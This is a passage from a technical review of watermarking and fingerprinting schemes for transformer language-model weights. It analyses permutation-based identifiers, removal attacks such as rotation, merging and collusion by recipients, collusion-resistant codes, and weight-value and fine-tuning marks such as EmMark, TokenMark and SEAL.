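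A rotation of the residual stream is more serious because it hides every slot at once. In a model with RMSNorm, Bob can multiply the normalisation gains into the next matrices and then apply an orthogonal matrix $Q$ to the whole stream. The feed-forward matrix becomes $Q^\top \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_1C_\pi$, where $\gamma$ holds the gains and $C_\pi$ is Alice's reordering of the neurons. Each column still belongs to one neuron, and the neurons are still in Alice's order, but each column points in a new direction and is no closer to its own original than to the other originals. The same happens to the heads and the embedding, so the detector would lose all 57 slots of Llama 3.2-3B.

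Ordinary compression can have the same effect. *ConQuR* (2026) rotates the residual stream, as the *QuaRot* method of Ashkboos and colleagues does, and can pair a second rotation with the value path. Luan and colleagues got perfect results in their quantisation tests, but they used PyTorch's 8-bit method and AutoGPTQ. Neither rotates the residual stream, so the results don't extend to models compressed with these rotations.

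Alice can probably undo the rotation before she looks for the order. The method comes from Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, who use it to test whether two models are related. If the suspect embedding is $E' = EQ$, then

$$E^\top E' = (E^\top E)\,Q .$$

The matrix $E^\top E$ is symmetric, and its eigenvalues are all positive if the embedding has full rank, as it normally does when the vocabulary is much larger than the embedding dimension. Any invertible matrix can be written in exactly one way as a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues times an orthogonal matrix, much as a nonzero complex number is a length times a direction. In this factorization, called the polar decomposition, the orthogonal part is $Q$ here. If the embedding has also changed a little, the same calculation gives the rotation that fits best.

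Alice then multiplies the suspect feed-forward matrix by $Q$, which leaves $\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W_1C_\pi$. She multiplies the gains into her original matrix too, and matches the columns as before. Combining the gains with the matrices cancels any scaling that Bob applied, so she no longer needs to normalise the rows. She loses the residual stream's own slot, which adds only one erasure, because the matrix she recovers combines her reordering with Bob's rotation and she can't separate the two.

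To test how well the calculation withstands noise, Zhang and Goldstein added random noise as large as the embedding weights to Llama 3.2-3B. Their alignment score, which is 1 for a perfect match, was still 0.992, while the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They ran this test on unrotated models, but the result should also hold for rotated ones. Rotating the suspect embedding by $Q$ multiplies the recovered matrix by $Q$, and random noise of this kind has the same distribution in every direction.

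However, they didn't use the method to recover a watermark, and they warn that their numerical methods could miss some combinations of transformations. After finding the orthogonal matrix, they look for a permutation close to it, but an arbitrary rotation isn't close to a permutation, so Alice would need a different check, such as whether $EQ$ reproduces most of $E'$. Nobody has tested the full procedure, which would recover a recipient's mark from a rotated model with a disguised value matrix.

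### Merging the marked copy with another model

Luan and colleagues also name a threat they didn't test, model merging, which combines the weights of two models, often by averaging them. They cite experiments in which merging defeated marks embedded during quantisation, and they expect it to disrupt the order of the weights as well.

Whether the watermark survives averaging probably depends on how Bob aligns the two models. If he averages his copy with a related model whose neurons are in a different order, he combines unrelated neurons and is likely to ruin the result, so he has to align them first. If he rearranges the other model to match his copy, Alice's order remains, and the other model's weights act as noise, which linear assignment may well tolerate. If he rearranges his copy to match the other model, he replaces her order in every slot before averaging, and the merged model no longer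 contains his identifier.

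## How much an order can store, and what recipients learn by comparing copies

Existing schemes store far fewer bits than the upper limit, which depends on how many orders leave the model working. The 2023 scheme stores 8 bits in each slot, and the identifier that Luan and colleagues put into Llama 2 7B is 24 bits for the whole model.

### Counting the permitted orders

If a slot has $R$ permitted orders, choosing one of them records $\log_2 R$ bits. When $d$ items can go in any order, this is

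$$\log_2 d! = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\log_2 j \approx d\,(\log_2 d - 1.44),$$

where the approximation holds for large $d$. In a feed-forward block of Llama 2 7B, the first place can hold any of 11,008 neurons, a choice worth 13.4 bits. The second place has one neuron fewer to choose from, and the last has no choice at all. The average is just under 12 bits per neuron.

For grouped-query attention with $h_k$ groups of $g$ query heads, Luan and colleagues count $h_k!\,(g!)^{h_k}$ permitted orders. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 query heads, like Llama 2 7B, but they are divided into eight groups of four.

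| Slot | Permitted orders | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons of one feed-forward block, Llama 2 7B | $11{,}008!$ | 131,923 |
| Residual stream, Llama 2 7B | $4{,}096!$ | 43,250 |
| 32 separate heads, Llama 2 7B | $32!$ | 118 |
| 8 groups of 4 query heads, Llama 3.1-8B | $8! \times (4!)^8$ | 52 |

Over all 32 layers, Llama 2 7B could store about 4.27 million bits, or half a megabyte. The order of the heads accounts for less than 0.1% of this. Reordering the value side of the heads, which neither scheme does, would add about 716 bits per head, or 730,000 in total.

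Allowing only derangements reduces the capacity of an order by about 1.44 bits, however many items there are, which is negligible for a feed-forward block. A slot with eight groups of four heads loses this amount nine times, once for the order of the groups and once for the order within each group, so its capacity drops from 52 bits to 39.

One reason for using so little of this capacity is that 24 bits are enough to number ten million recipients. Another is that Alice couldn't detect errors if she used a slot's full capacity. Every order would then be a valid message, so confusing two similar neurons would turn one valid message into another.

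In principle, protecting against such mistakes takes little capacity. Suppose Alice wants to read the right message even when 100 of the 11,008 neurons turn up in the wrong place. Any two orders in her codebook must then differ in more than 200 places. She could build the codebook by picking an order, striking out all orders that differ from it in at most 200 places, and repeating this until none are left. Each pick strikes out about $2^{2{,}681}$ orders, so she would end up with at least $2^{129{,}242}$ and lose 2% of the capacity. This proves that such a codebook exists, but she couldn't write it down or search it. Practical schemes give up most of the capacity for a structure that a program can decode quickly.

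### TransMark and swapped neurons

Swapping neurons in pairs is one such structure. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2027), in *TransMark*, use swaps in the feed-forward blocks to store what they describe as a large amount of information. (The paper appeared online in 2026, ahead of the January 2027 issue of *Computer Standards and Interfaces*.) Its abstract lists three ways to choose the neurons:

- pair neurons that differ in norm (the length of their weight vector) and direction;
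- prefer neurons to which the model's output is less sensitive;
- run a few calibration texts through the model and take the neurons with the smallest gradient importance, meaning roughly that small changes to their weights would affect the model's error least.

According to the abstract, the marked models kept their accuracy, and the mark withstood quantisation, random noise and minor fine-tuning. A component based on Hamming codes corrects errors in reading the mark.

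If each pair stores one bit, swapped or not swapped, a block of Llama 2 7B has room for 5,504 bits. That is 4% of its capacity, but Alice can read every bit separately. Let $a$ and $b$ be the original weights of the two neurons, and $a'$ and $b'$ the weights she now finds in their places. With her original at hand, she can compute

$$t = (a'-b')\cdot(a-b),$$

which is positive if the neurons are in their old places and negative if they have changed places. If noise with standard deviation $s$ has disturbed every weight, she misreads the bit with probability $\Phi\big(-\lVert a-b\rVert/(\sqrt2\,s)\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a distance of $4s$ between the neurons this is 0.2%, and at a distance of $s$ it is 24%.

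This explains the first way of choosing pairs, since neurons with different norms or directions are far apart. But the choice probably matters only for near-duplicates, because unrelated neurons in a large model are already far enough apart.

A Hamming code can correct occasional mistakes. The best-known version adds three check bits to every four data bits, and each check bit makes the number of ones in a certain set of positions even. The data bits 1011 become 0110011, with the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. Suppose Alice reads 0110111 instead. The checks for positions 1 and 4 fail and the check for position 2 passes, so the wrong bit is in position $1 + 4 = 5$. Two mistakes among the same seven bits would make her change a third bit that was right. With this version, the block would hold 3,144 data bits.

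The other two ways of choosing neurons are harder to explain. According to the abstract, the sensitivity-based choice is meant to reduce changes in the model's output, but the abstract also describes the reordering as a strict mathematical symmetry. If two neurons swap places along with all their weights, the output can change only through rounding, however important the neurons are to the model, and that effect is small even when every slot is reordered. The choice could matter slightly more in a model that stores its weights at 4 bits, because neighbouring weights often share one scale factor and moving a neuron gives its weights new neighbours.

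Sensitivity might matter more for how well the mark survives. Fine-tuning should barely change neurons with small gradients, so their order would stay readable. However, pruning may well remove these neurons first, and once both neurons of a pair are zero, $t$ is also zero and the bit is lost.

### Averaging copies in different orders

Suppose Bob now teams up with Carol, who has another copy. Fernandez and colleagues expect that combining several kinds of transformation makes collusion harder, because the two copies then differ a great deal and the recipients can't tell which operations Alice applied. Neither they nor Luan and colleagues tested this, so we have to use the symmetries, with some help from experiments on related problems, to work out what colluders can do.

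The obvious attack is to average the two copies. It works well against many marks that change weight values: *BlackCATT* (2026) found that, of several modifications, averaging two copies disrupted such a mark most and still kept task accuracy high. It fails when the copies have different orders. In the three-neuron block from the first section, Bob might have the order 1, 2, 3 and Carol the order 3, 1, 2. Averaging their matrices gives

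$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $(1,2)$, the neurons have the values $1.5$, $0$ and $0.5$, and the output is $2.5$. Bob's and Carol's copies both output $1$ for the same input.

Leaving out the activation function shows what goes wrong in general. If Carol has neuron $\pi(i)$ where Bob has neuron $i$, the averaged block computes

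$$\sum_i \frac{x\cdot(w_i+w_{\pi(i)})}{2}\cdot\frac{v_i+v_{\pi(i)}}{2} = \frac12\sum_i (x\cdot w_i)\,v_i + \frac14\sum_i\Big[(x\cdot w_i)\,v_{\pi(i)} + (x\cdot w_{\pi(i)})\,v_i\Big].$$

If recipients average the weights of two copies whose neurons are in unrelated orders, half of the correct output remains, mixed with terms that connect the input of one neuron to the output of another. With $c$ such copies, only $1/c$ remains. Each layer then receives the damaged output of the previous layer.

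Two groups use this effect on purpose. Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, try to stop people from merging a published fine-tuned model into their own. They reorder the published model's feed-forward neurons to move its weights as far as possible from those of the public base model, and they rescale its attention heads. They report that in tests on image classifiers, an image generator and Llama 2, the protected model works as before, but merging it with another model severely degrades the merged model.

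*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against recipients who collude by averaging their copies. It puts a 48-bit identifier in the images that a model generates, and uses the order only to make averaged copies work badly. Each user gets a different order, scaling and set of sign flips in one small module with 128 channels. Averaging two users' copies of Stable Diffusion v2 raised the FID, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, from 23 to 79. It is unclear how much of this increase comes from the order, since a sign flip alone can make two weights cancel.

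### Exchanging whole blocks

Bob and Carol can swap blocks instead of averaging their copies. If the residual stream has the same order in both copies, Carol's feed-forward block computes the same function as Bob's block in the same layer, so Bob can replace his block with hers and the model's outputs won't change, beyond rounding. The same holds for attention blocks, as long as he replaces all four matrices together.

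The exchange works even if Alice has combined her marks. In the 2023 experiments, the reordering, the query–key rotations and the scaling all cancel within a single block and the normalisation step before it, and the residual stream keeps its original order. Bob and Carol can therefore exchange each block together with its normalisation step without knowing what Alice did to them. Fernandez and colleagues argue that colluders can't identify the operations, but this attack doesn't require them to.

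*Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes (2023)* studies networks watermarked in other ways. In its early experiments, taking each weight at random from one of the copies gave similar results to averaging the copies. With an order-based mark, picking single weights at random would break the model, as averaging does, but picking whole blocks leaves it intact.

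Exchanging blocks is still a poor way for a small group to hide. If Bob contributes all the attention blocks of LLaMA-7B and Carol all the feed-forward blocks, Alice reads 32 of Bob's bytes and 32 of Carol's. Either set is overwhelming evidence by her test, so she catches both. With 100 recipients, her threshold is seven matching bytes. If ten of them divide the 64 blocks, at least one must contribute seven or more, and only a larger group can keep every member below the threshold.

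This calculation assumes that Alice drew the identifiers at random. If she numbered her recipients in sequence, colluders could frame another recipient without the luck that a forgery by random shuffling needs. For example, recipient 258's identifier ends in the bytes 1 and 2, and recipient 515's ends in 2 and 3, with all other bytes zero. If recipient 258 replaces his last block with recipient 515's, the identifier in his copy ends in 1 and 3, which makes it recipient 259's.

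### Aligning two copies

Luan and colleagues also reorder the residual stream, so their recipients can't exchange blocks straight away. Carol's block would take the wrong coordinates as input. They first have to align the copies, which is easier for them than reading the mark is for Alice. Each column of Bob's embedding matrix also appears in Carol's, number for number, in another place. They can find the matches by sorting the columns. Then they

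1. put Carol's residual stream in Bob's order throughout her model;
2. match the neurons in each layer by their input weights;
3. match the attention heads as whole blocks, or the groups first and then the query heads within them.

If a recipient has fine-tuned a copy, its weights no longer match the other copies exactly, but linear assignment works between two copies just as it does between a copy and the original. Wei and colleagues use linear assignment to find the order farthest from the base model, and the same algorithm can find the closest.

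Transformations that change values don't stop colluders from aligning their copies either. *Model Unmerging* (2025) criticises Wei and colleagues' random scaling because someone can estimate the factor for each dimension and align the models with high accuracy. For a rotated query–key pair, colluders have thousands of weights from which to work out a single angle. Fei and colleagues' formulas imply that the first layer of their module contains the same 128 filters in any two users' copies, with each filter multiplied by some nonzero number and moved to another place. Colluders should be able to match the filters by the absolute value of their cosine similarity, then average the aligned copies without harming the model.

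Averaging aligned copies does not remove a purely order-based mark. Once Carol's copy is aligned to Bob's, the two are identical, so their average is Bob's own file. But alignment also lets Bob and Carol exchange blocks, which can defeat the error-correcting code. In Llama 3.2-3B, they might take 29 of the 57 slots from Bob and 28 from Carol. Every order is valid, so Alice detects no erasures. The result differs from Bob's codeword by 28 errors, and $2 \times 28 = 56$ exceeds the 54 that the code can handle. Decoding fails unless the two codewords happen to share a symbol. In Llama 3.2-1B, three recipients can defeat the code by contributing 11 slots each.

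Alice can still identify a colluder by comparing what she reads with every codeword she has issued. In Llama 3.2-3B, any two codewords agree in at most two slots. An innocent recipient's codeword therefore matches a mixture of $c$ copies in at most $2c$ slots, while at least one colluder's codeword matches it in $57/c$ or more. With five colluders, these bounds are 10 and 12 slots, so the closest codeword always belongs to a colluder. This is no longer guaranteed with six.

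### What the differences reveal

Bob and Carol can compare their copies to learn how their orders differ. If Alice drew each recipient's order uniformly at random, they learn nothing about the original order, even if other recipients join them. This is because their copies would have been just as likely if Alice had started from any other arrangement of the same neurons.

This also applies to places where the copies agree. When both copies have the same neuron in a place, it is no more likely to be the original one (a fixed point) than any other neuron is. Two random orders of $d$ items agree at a given place with probability $1/d$, and both have the original item there with probability $1/d^2$. So when they agree, the chance that the item is the original one is $1/d$.

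Luan and colleagues avoid fixed points by using derangements, which are orders that leave no item in its original position. Fixed points are a danger if the marks leave most items in place, as a scheme that swaps only a few selected neurons would. Colluders comparing several copies could then infer the original order from the neurons that never move. When slots are thoroughly shuffled, derangements reveal more than uniformly random orders do, because colluders can use every copy to rule out one original position for each item.

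This hardly matters for thousands of neurons, but a group of three query heads in Llama 3.2-3B has only two derangements. Suppose the heads are in the order $p, q, r$ in Bob's copy and $r, p, q$ in Carol's. The original first head was neither $p$ nor $r$, so it was $q$. By the same reasoning, $r$ came second and $p$ third. Two recipients have different derangements in about half of the groups, and there they can work out Alice's original order. They gain little from knowing it, since they can hide the identifier without it.

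### What a collusion-resistant code would need

In the 1990s, the cryptographers Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes for tracing colluders who compare their copies. The codes rely on the marking assumption that colluders can change the mark only where their copies differ, because they can't find it elsewhere. *AquaLoRA* (2024) observed this pattern when averaging two marked image models. Bits that matched in both copies nearly always survived, and the others came out at random.

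Swapped pairs fit the assumption that colluders can detect only the bits on which their copies differ. If two neurons are in opposite places in Bob's and Carol's copies, Bob and Carol have found one bit of the mark and can set it as they like. If both copies have the same bit, they can't tell the pair from unmarked neurons. With random bits, five colluders would miss one pair in 16 on average.

Boneh and Shaw showed that binary codes can't eliminate the risk of error when two or more recipients collude. In 2003 Gábor Tardos found much shorter codes. For each position, Alice secretly draws a probability $p$ and gives each recipient a 1 there with that probability. Wherever the leaked copy has a 1, she adds $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ to the score of everyone who also has a 1 and subtracts $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ from everyone else's. For $p = 0.1$, she adds 3 or subtracts $0.33$. An innocent recipient's score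 averages zero, and the colluders' total grows as she scores more positions.

Against $c$ colluders, Tardos's original construction needs $100\,c^2\lceil\ln(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ bits, where $\varepsilon$ is the risk of accusing a particular innocent recipient. For 100 recipients and a total risk of one in a million, this comes to $1{,}900\,c^2$ bits. Fei and colleagues doubt that model fingerprints can hold enough bits for such codes, and 48 bits are far too few. The neurons in Llama 2 7B can form 176,128 pairs, which at one bit per pair is enough for nine colluders.

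The main obstacle is the marking assumption, that colluders can't change a hidden bit on which all their copies agree. In an image or a film, they would have to find the bit or damage the content. In a Transformer, they can reorder every neuron without finding the hidden bits, including pairs that are in the same order in all their copies, and Bob can do this without Carol's help. A tracing code helps Alice only against recipients who mix parts of their copies without changing the order within each part.

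## Language-model marks that change weights or fine-tune the model

An owner can also store the identifier in the values of the weights or in the model's response to a secret input, instead of in the order of the weights. A recipient who reorders the weights of such a copy moves the identifier without overwriting it, so the owner can still read it after restoring the original order. These schemes change what the model computes, if only slightly, and some need a training run for every copy.

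### New values for a few token embeddings

Guo and colleagues at Lenovo put the mark in the embedding matrix, which has a row of $d$ weights for every token. They calculate the new values by solving equations, so marking a copy takes no training.

Alice picks 50 tokens at random. She shuffles each token's row with a secret permutation and replaces the last $t$ weights, where $t$ is between 5 and 20. The shuffled row $w$ has to satisfy $t$ linear equations,

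$$A\,w^\top = 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad A_2\,w_2^\top = -A_1\,w_1^\top,$$

where $w_2$ holds the new values, $w_1$ holds the other weights, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the matching columns of $A$. She then divides the new values by a scaling factor (1,000 in the recommended setting) so that they don't stand out, and undoes the shuffle.

For example, if one equation has coefficients $(1,2,4)$ and the shuffled row of weights is $(0.2, 0.3, x)$, then $0.2 + 0.6 + 4x = 0$, so $x = -0.2$. With a scaling factor of 10, Alice stores $-0.02$.

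The coefficients are products of queries and keys from the first attention layer. These products stay the same when Bob reorders the heads or the residual stream, or multiplies the queries and keys by paired invertible matrices. As printed, the algorithm multiplies one token's query by its own key, which gives one number, but it needs $d$ coefficients. It would work if Alice multiplied one token's query by the keys of $d$ tokens. She also tries several shuffles of the coefficients and keeps one that doesn't lead to extreme solutions.

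To read the mark, Alice computes the coefficients from the suspect model and shuffles each marked row with its secret permutation. She multiplies the last $t$ weights by the scaling factor and adds up the left-hand sides of the equations. The total should be near zero. She repeats this with many random permutations and checks where the key's total ranks by size. In the example, the key gives 0 and the other five orders give totals between 0.1 and 12.38. A position counts as a hit if its total is among the smallest 20%, and Alice might require 30 hits out of 50.

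### Why the detector needs the original embeddings

If Bob reorders the residual stream, the coefficients stay the same but the weights in every embedding row change places, so Alice's secret permutation picks out the wrong weights. She therefore restores the original order before testing the key, using cosine similarity to match the columns of the suspect embedding matrix to those of her original, as De Sousa Trias and colleagues did for neurons.

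This should work well on a copy that Bob has only reordered. Each column of Llama 3's embedding matrix has 128,256 weights, and marking 50 rows changes at most 50 of them. Reordering the neurons or heads doesn't affect the embedding matrix. Even if Bob shuffles every slot at random, which would erase an order-based identifier, Alice can still find his identifier.

Guo and colleagues say their experiments confirm resistance to permutation, scaling and invertible matrices, but they report experiments only on pruning, quantisation, fine-tuning, collusion and rival claims of ownership. A rotation of the residual stream would also defeat the matching by cosine similarity, so Alice would have to undo it first, perhaps with the polar decomposition described earlier.

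Alice needs her original model anyway, so she has little reason to compute the coefficients from the suspect one. If she computed them once from the original and stored them, fine-tuning couldn't change them. The algorithm leaves the normalisation gains out of these products, so compression programs that fold the gains into the query and key matrices also change the products.

The key may rank well mainly because it picks out unusually small weights, and less because those weights satisfy the equations. Each random permutation moves $t$ ordinary weights into the last places, where Alice multiplies them by 1,000, so nearly all the random totals are very large. If the coefficients behave like random numbers, the solutions are typically a few dozen times as large as an ordinary weight, so dividing them by 1,000 leaves them close to zero. For rows of 4,096 weights and $t = 10$, a rough calculation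 puts the key in about the best 5% even if Alice uses unrelated coefficients.

### Results on Llama3-8B, Phi3-4B and Gemma-2B

Guo and colleagues ran ten benchmarks on each model. Llama3-8B averaged 65.6 before marking and between 65.6 and 66.1 afterwards. Phi3-4B's average rose from 72.2 to about 73.7, which is hard to attribute to a few altered embeddings. Most of the marked model's scores hardly vary with $t$, but they differ from the unmarked model's by up to seven points, so the team may have evaluated the unmarked model under different settings. Gemma-2B scored below 1% on two of the tests even without a mark. This suggests that the model often failed to give an answer in the expected form, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of the mark.

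Detection was close to 100% after the team set 10% of the weights to zero. It declined with heavier pruning, but the models also lost much of their accuracy when more than 30% of the weights were pruned. After quantisation to 8 or 4 bits, detection stayed at 100% except for Gemma-2B at 4 bits in the multi-user mode, where it fell to 84%.

Fine-tuning the marked models for five passes over up to 100,000 examples did more damage. The table shows the lowest and highest share of marked positions that still ranked in the best 20%, across two settings of $t$ and both the single-user and multi-user modes.

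| Model | 10,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 100% | 100% | 76–100% |
| Phi3-4B | 100% | 100% | 80–100% |
| Gemma-2B | 64–100% | 76–96% | 76–82% |

(Two of the Gemma results can't be right as printed, because they put more positions in the best 1% than in the best 10%.)

### How many hits are enough

From these results, Guo and colleagues estimate how often Alice would find the mark after fine-tuning. They assume that each of the 50 positions has an 80% chance of being a hit, independently of the others. The probability of at least 30 hits is then

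$$\sum_{k=30}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{50-k} \approx 0.9997 .$$

An innocent recipient's key has a 20% chance of a hit at each position. Exchanging 0.8 and 0.2 in the formula gives a false-accusation probability of $6.9 \times 10^{-10}$ for one recipient, or about 0.007% for accusing anyone among 100,000. For weaker models such as Gemma-2B, the paper assumes a 70% hit rate and lowers the threshold to 28, which gives a 98.8% detection rate and a 0.2% risk of a false accusation. At 64%, the lowest hit rate in the table, Alice would find the mark only about 90% of the time.

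For innocent recipients, it is reasonable to assume that hits at different positions are independent, because their keys are random permutations that Alice drew separately for each position.

Assuming that positions match independently is much less reasonable for the recipient who leaked the model. All 50 positions share the same coefficients and training, so many can fail together if training disturbs the coefficients. Suppose half of all leaked models have a hit rate of 95% and the other half 65%. The average is still 80%, but Alice now fails to detect the mark in about 9% of the models instead of 0.03%. The calculation therefore supports the low risk of a false accusation better than it supports the high detection rate.

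### Averaging up to eight copies

Averaging copies with different neuron orders breaks the model, but here all recipients' copies have the same order, so Bob and Carol can average theirs without breaking it. In the multi-user mode, Alice gives each recipient a different set of marked rows. She also adds noise to the unmarked rows so that recipients can't find the marked ones by comparing copies. To do this, she rotates the rows with a secret orthogonal matrix, sets some entries to plus or minus the standard deviation of the embedding weights, and rotates the rows back.

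Guo and colleagues averaged up to eight copies and tested each colluder's key on the result. They report detecting all eight for Llama3-8B with $t = 5$ and a scaling factor of 1,000. However, they counted positions ranked in the best 50% and took any count above chance as a sign of the mark, whereas the detection rule above requires 30 positions in the best 20%.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Bob's marked row gives a total near zero, while the same row in Carol's copy is unmarked and gives an ordinary random total. The total is linear in the weights, so for the average of $c$ copies it is about $(c-1)/c$ times an ordinary one. If the ordinary totals roughly follow a normal distribution, and we ignore the added noise, Bob's key gives these results:

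| Copies averaged | Expected positions in the best 20% | Expected positions in the best 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 19 | 41 |
| 8 | 11 | 28 |
| Innocent recipient | 10 | 25 |

Even two colluders would fall far short of 30 hits. With eight, the count of 28 positions in the best half is slightly above chance, but an innocent recipient's key would do at least as well about one time in four. Alice could compare the raw counts instead of using a fixed threshold, but she would need many more than 50 positions to identify one of eight colluders with any confidence.

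### Single steps in quantised weights

An earlier scheme by Zhang and Koushanfar (2024), in *EmMark*, marks models that the owner has already compressed to 8 or 4 bits. At 4 bits, a weight can only be one of 16 whole-number levels, so the smallest possible change is a full step. Alice has to choose weights for which a step does little harm, and gives each weight $W_i$ the score

$$S_i = \alpha\left|\frac{1}{W_i}\right| + \beta\left|\frac{\max(a)}{a_i - \min(a)}\right| ,$$

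where $a_i$ measures how strongly the weight's channel is active in the full-precision model. Lower scores are better. The first term favours large weights, which a single step changes by a smaller proportion. The second favours channels that matter to the model, where Bob can't make many changes without damaging it. Alice leaves out weights at the highest or lowest level.

The model's owner collects 50 to 60 times as many good candidate weights as she needs, then uses a secret random seed to pick the final ones. She stores a bit by adding 1 to a weight or subtracting 1 from it. If a weight was 5 in her original and is now 6, she reads $+1$. To find the chosen weights again, she needs the original quantised weights, the full-precision model's activations, the seed, and the settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

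Zhang and Koushanfar put 40 bits in every matrix of 4-bit weights and read all of them back. Marking takes less than half a second per matrix on an ordinary processor, and under ten minutes for a model with 30 billion parameters. LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity stayed at 9.47. Changing 40 randomly chosen weights per matrix instead raised the perplexity of OPT-2.7B, an open model from Meta, from 14.6 to 27.9, so the choice of weights clearly mattered for that model.

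Their main removal test is less informative. They changed 300 random weights in each matrix of OPT-2.7B and could still read over 99% of the bits. But even the smallest matrix has about 6.6 million weights, so 300 random changes would hit one of the 40 marked weights only about once in 500 matrices. They didn't test pruning, which they expected to ruin an already compressed model. They also argued that the usual way of fine-tuning a quantised model leaves the stored weights unchanged and only adds small matrices beside them.

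Guo and colleagues' comparison table lists EmMark as unable to resist pruning and permutation, although Zhang and Koushanfar tested neither. The permutation rating is fair for the published procedure, which looks for each bit in a fixed place. But Alice already has the original quantised weights, so she could match the neurons and restore their order before reading the bits. Guo and colleagues' own detector includes this kind of matching, which should help EmMark just as much.

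Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) later reported a much worse result for EmMark in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, where it raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5.3 to 416. However, the model's HellaSwag score barely changed, from 66.4% to 65.8%, and its perplexity returned to 5.7 after their distillation attack. A model that predicts text so badly wouldn't normally keep its multiple-choice score. The high perplexity may come from how they adapted EmMark to their models, so it isn't good evidence that the original scheme harms a quantised model.

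### A second behaviour behind permuted inputs

With TokenMark, the owner fine-tunes a model to work normally on ordinary inputs but produce a secret signal when someone shuffles the inputs using a permutation that serves as the key. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2024) first called the scheme *Hufu*, after an ancient Chinese token made in two matching halves.

Let $Z$ hold the token vectors that enter the first block. Multiplying by a permutation matrix $P$ shuffles the coordinates within each vector and leaves the tokens in their places. An ordinary model would produce nonsense from $ZP$, because its weights expect the coordinates in the usual order. By the symmetry of the residual stream, this nonsense equals the output of a different set of weights on the usual input:

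$$F(ZP,\,\theta)\,P^{-1} = F(Z,\,P(\theta)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P(\theta)$ for the same weights in another order. Nobody has to store this reordered version. The file contains only $\theta$, and the owner trains it to behave well in both roles.

A small decoder network turns the model's output into a vector of 256 numbers. Training pushes this vector towards a secret vector for shuffled inputs and away from it for normal inputs, while a penalty keeps the normal outputs close to the original model's. During training, a second "shadow" model learns to imitate the marked one, and the decoder learns to detect the signal in the shadow model too. This helps the mark carry over to a model that a thief trains on the marked model's outputs.

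To check a suspect model, the owner needs $P$, the decoder and the secret vector, but not the original weights. Xu and colleagues consider access through a remote interface sufficient, but the interface would have to accept vectors instead of text and return the model's internal features, which an ordinary chatbot service doesn't do.

They tested BERT, GPT-2 and three image models, each with 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 coordinates. Inserting the mark took between 140 and 357 seconds on one graphics card. In BERT and GPT-2, they could read the mark on every test input after fine-tuning the models for other tasks. In the image models, it also survived the insertion of a second mark by the same method. Tracing recipients would require a separate training run to mark each copy. A model with billions of parameters would need far more time and memory than the models tested.

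Reordering the stored weights affects TokenMark only if Bob reorders the residual stream. If he reorders neurons or heads, the blocks still compute the same function for every input, including the shuffled ones, so the signal changes only by rounding error.

If Bob reorders the residual stream, the owner's permutation $P$ no longer shuffles the right coordinates. For example, if $P$ swaps coordinates 1 and 2, and Bob has exchanged 2 and 3 throughout the model, the owner's test swaps what used to be coordinates 1 and 3. In general, if Bob's reordering is $R$, she tests $RPR^{-1}$ instead of the key $P$.

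She can correct this by testing with $R^{-1}PR$, but first she has to find $R$ by comparing Bob's embedding matrix with her own, so her detector needs at least part of the original model. The attacks that Xu and colleagues describe, including a search through 200,000 random keys, don't reorder the stored weights, so they don't test this correction.

### Marks in the hidden state

Two newer schemes write the mark into the hidden state, the contents of the residual stream at a chosen layer. Ding and colleagues look for directions in which the hidden state matters to the model's predictions but changes little under compression. They measure the first property with a matrix $F$, calculated from gradients, and the second with a matrix $C$, calculated by disturbing the hidden state with noise, dropout and low-dimensional projections. Solving

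$$Fu = \lambda Cu$$

gives a list of directions $u$, with a higher $\lambda$ for those that are important and stable. They skip the very highest, because changing the most important directions would harm the model, and the lowest, because a mark there would be easy to remove.

They then fine-tune the model so that, on secret test texts, the hidden state leans to one side or the other of several secret vectors, and its side for each vector encodes one bit. The detector runs the texts through the suspect model and needs the chosen directions, the secret vectors and the average hidden state of the original model. For Qwen2.5-7B, insertion took 31 minutes and 56 gigabytes of GPU memory, compared with 18 minutes and 30 gigabytes for ordinary fine-tuning.

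The results are modest for an identifier. Perplexity rose by 0.4 to 0.9 for four models, and from 59.5 to 77.3 for a DeepSeek chat model. After a distillation attack, Llama-3-8B kept only 62.5% of its bits, where guessing gives 50%. Messages longer than 16 bits damaged the models. Ding and colleagues also chose the number of directions for each model by seeing which setting survived the attack best, whereas an owner has to choose before the attack. With 16 directions instead of 64, Mistral-7B's detection score fell from 4.0 to −4.3 after the attack, meaning most of the bits had flipped.

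*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports much stronger results. It attaches each bit to a fact the model already knows, such as Paris being the capital of France. For every fact, Alice draws two perpendicular vectors, one for 0 and one for 1. She then looks for a small change $\delta_i$ to the hidden state at the word "Paris" that turns that state towards the vector for the chosen bit while the model still answers "France".

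To make the model produce these changes by itself, she edits the output matrix of a feed-forward block. If $k_i$ lists the neurons' activations for fact $i$, the edit is

$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(C_p + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1},$$

where $C_p$ describes the activations on ordinary text and limits the effect of the edit there. In this way, the scheme can store up to 1,024 bits without a full training run. To read a bit, Alice runs the fact through the suspect model and checks which of the two vectors is closer to the hidden state. She needs the facts and the vectors, but not the original weights.

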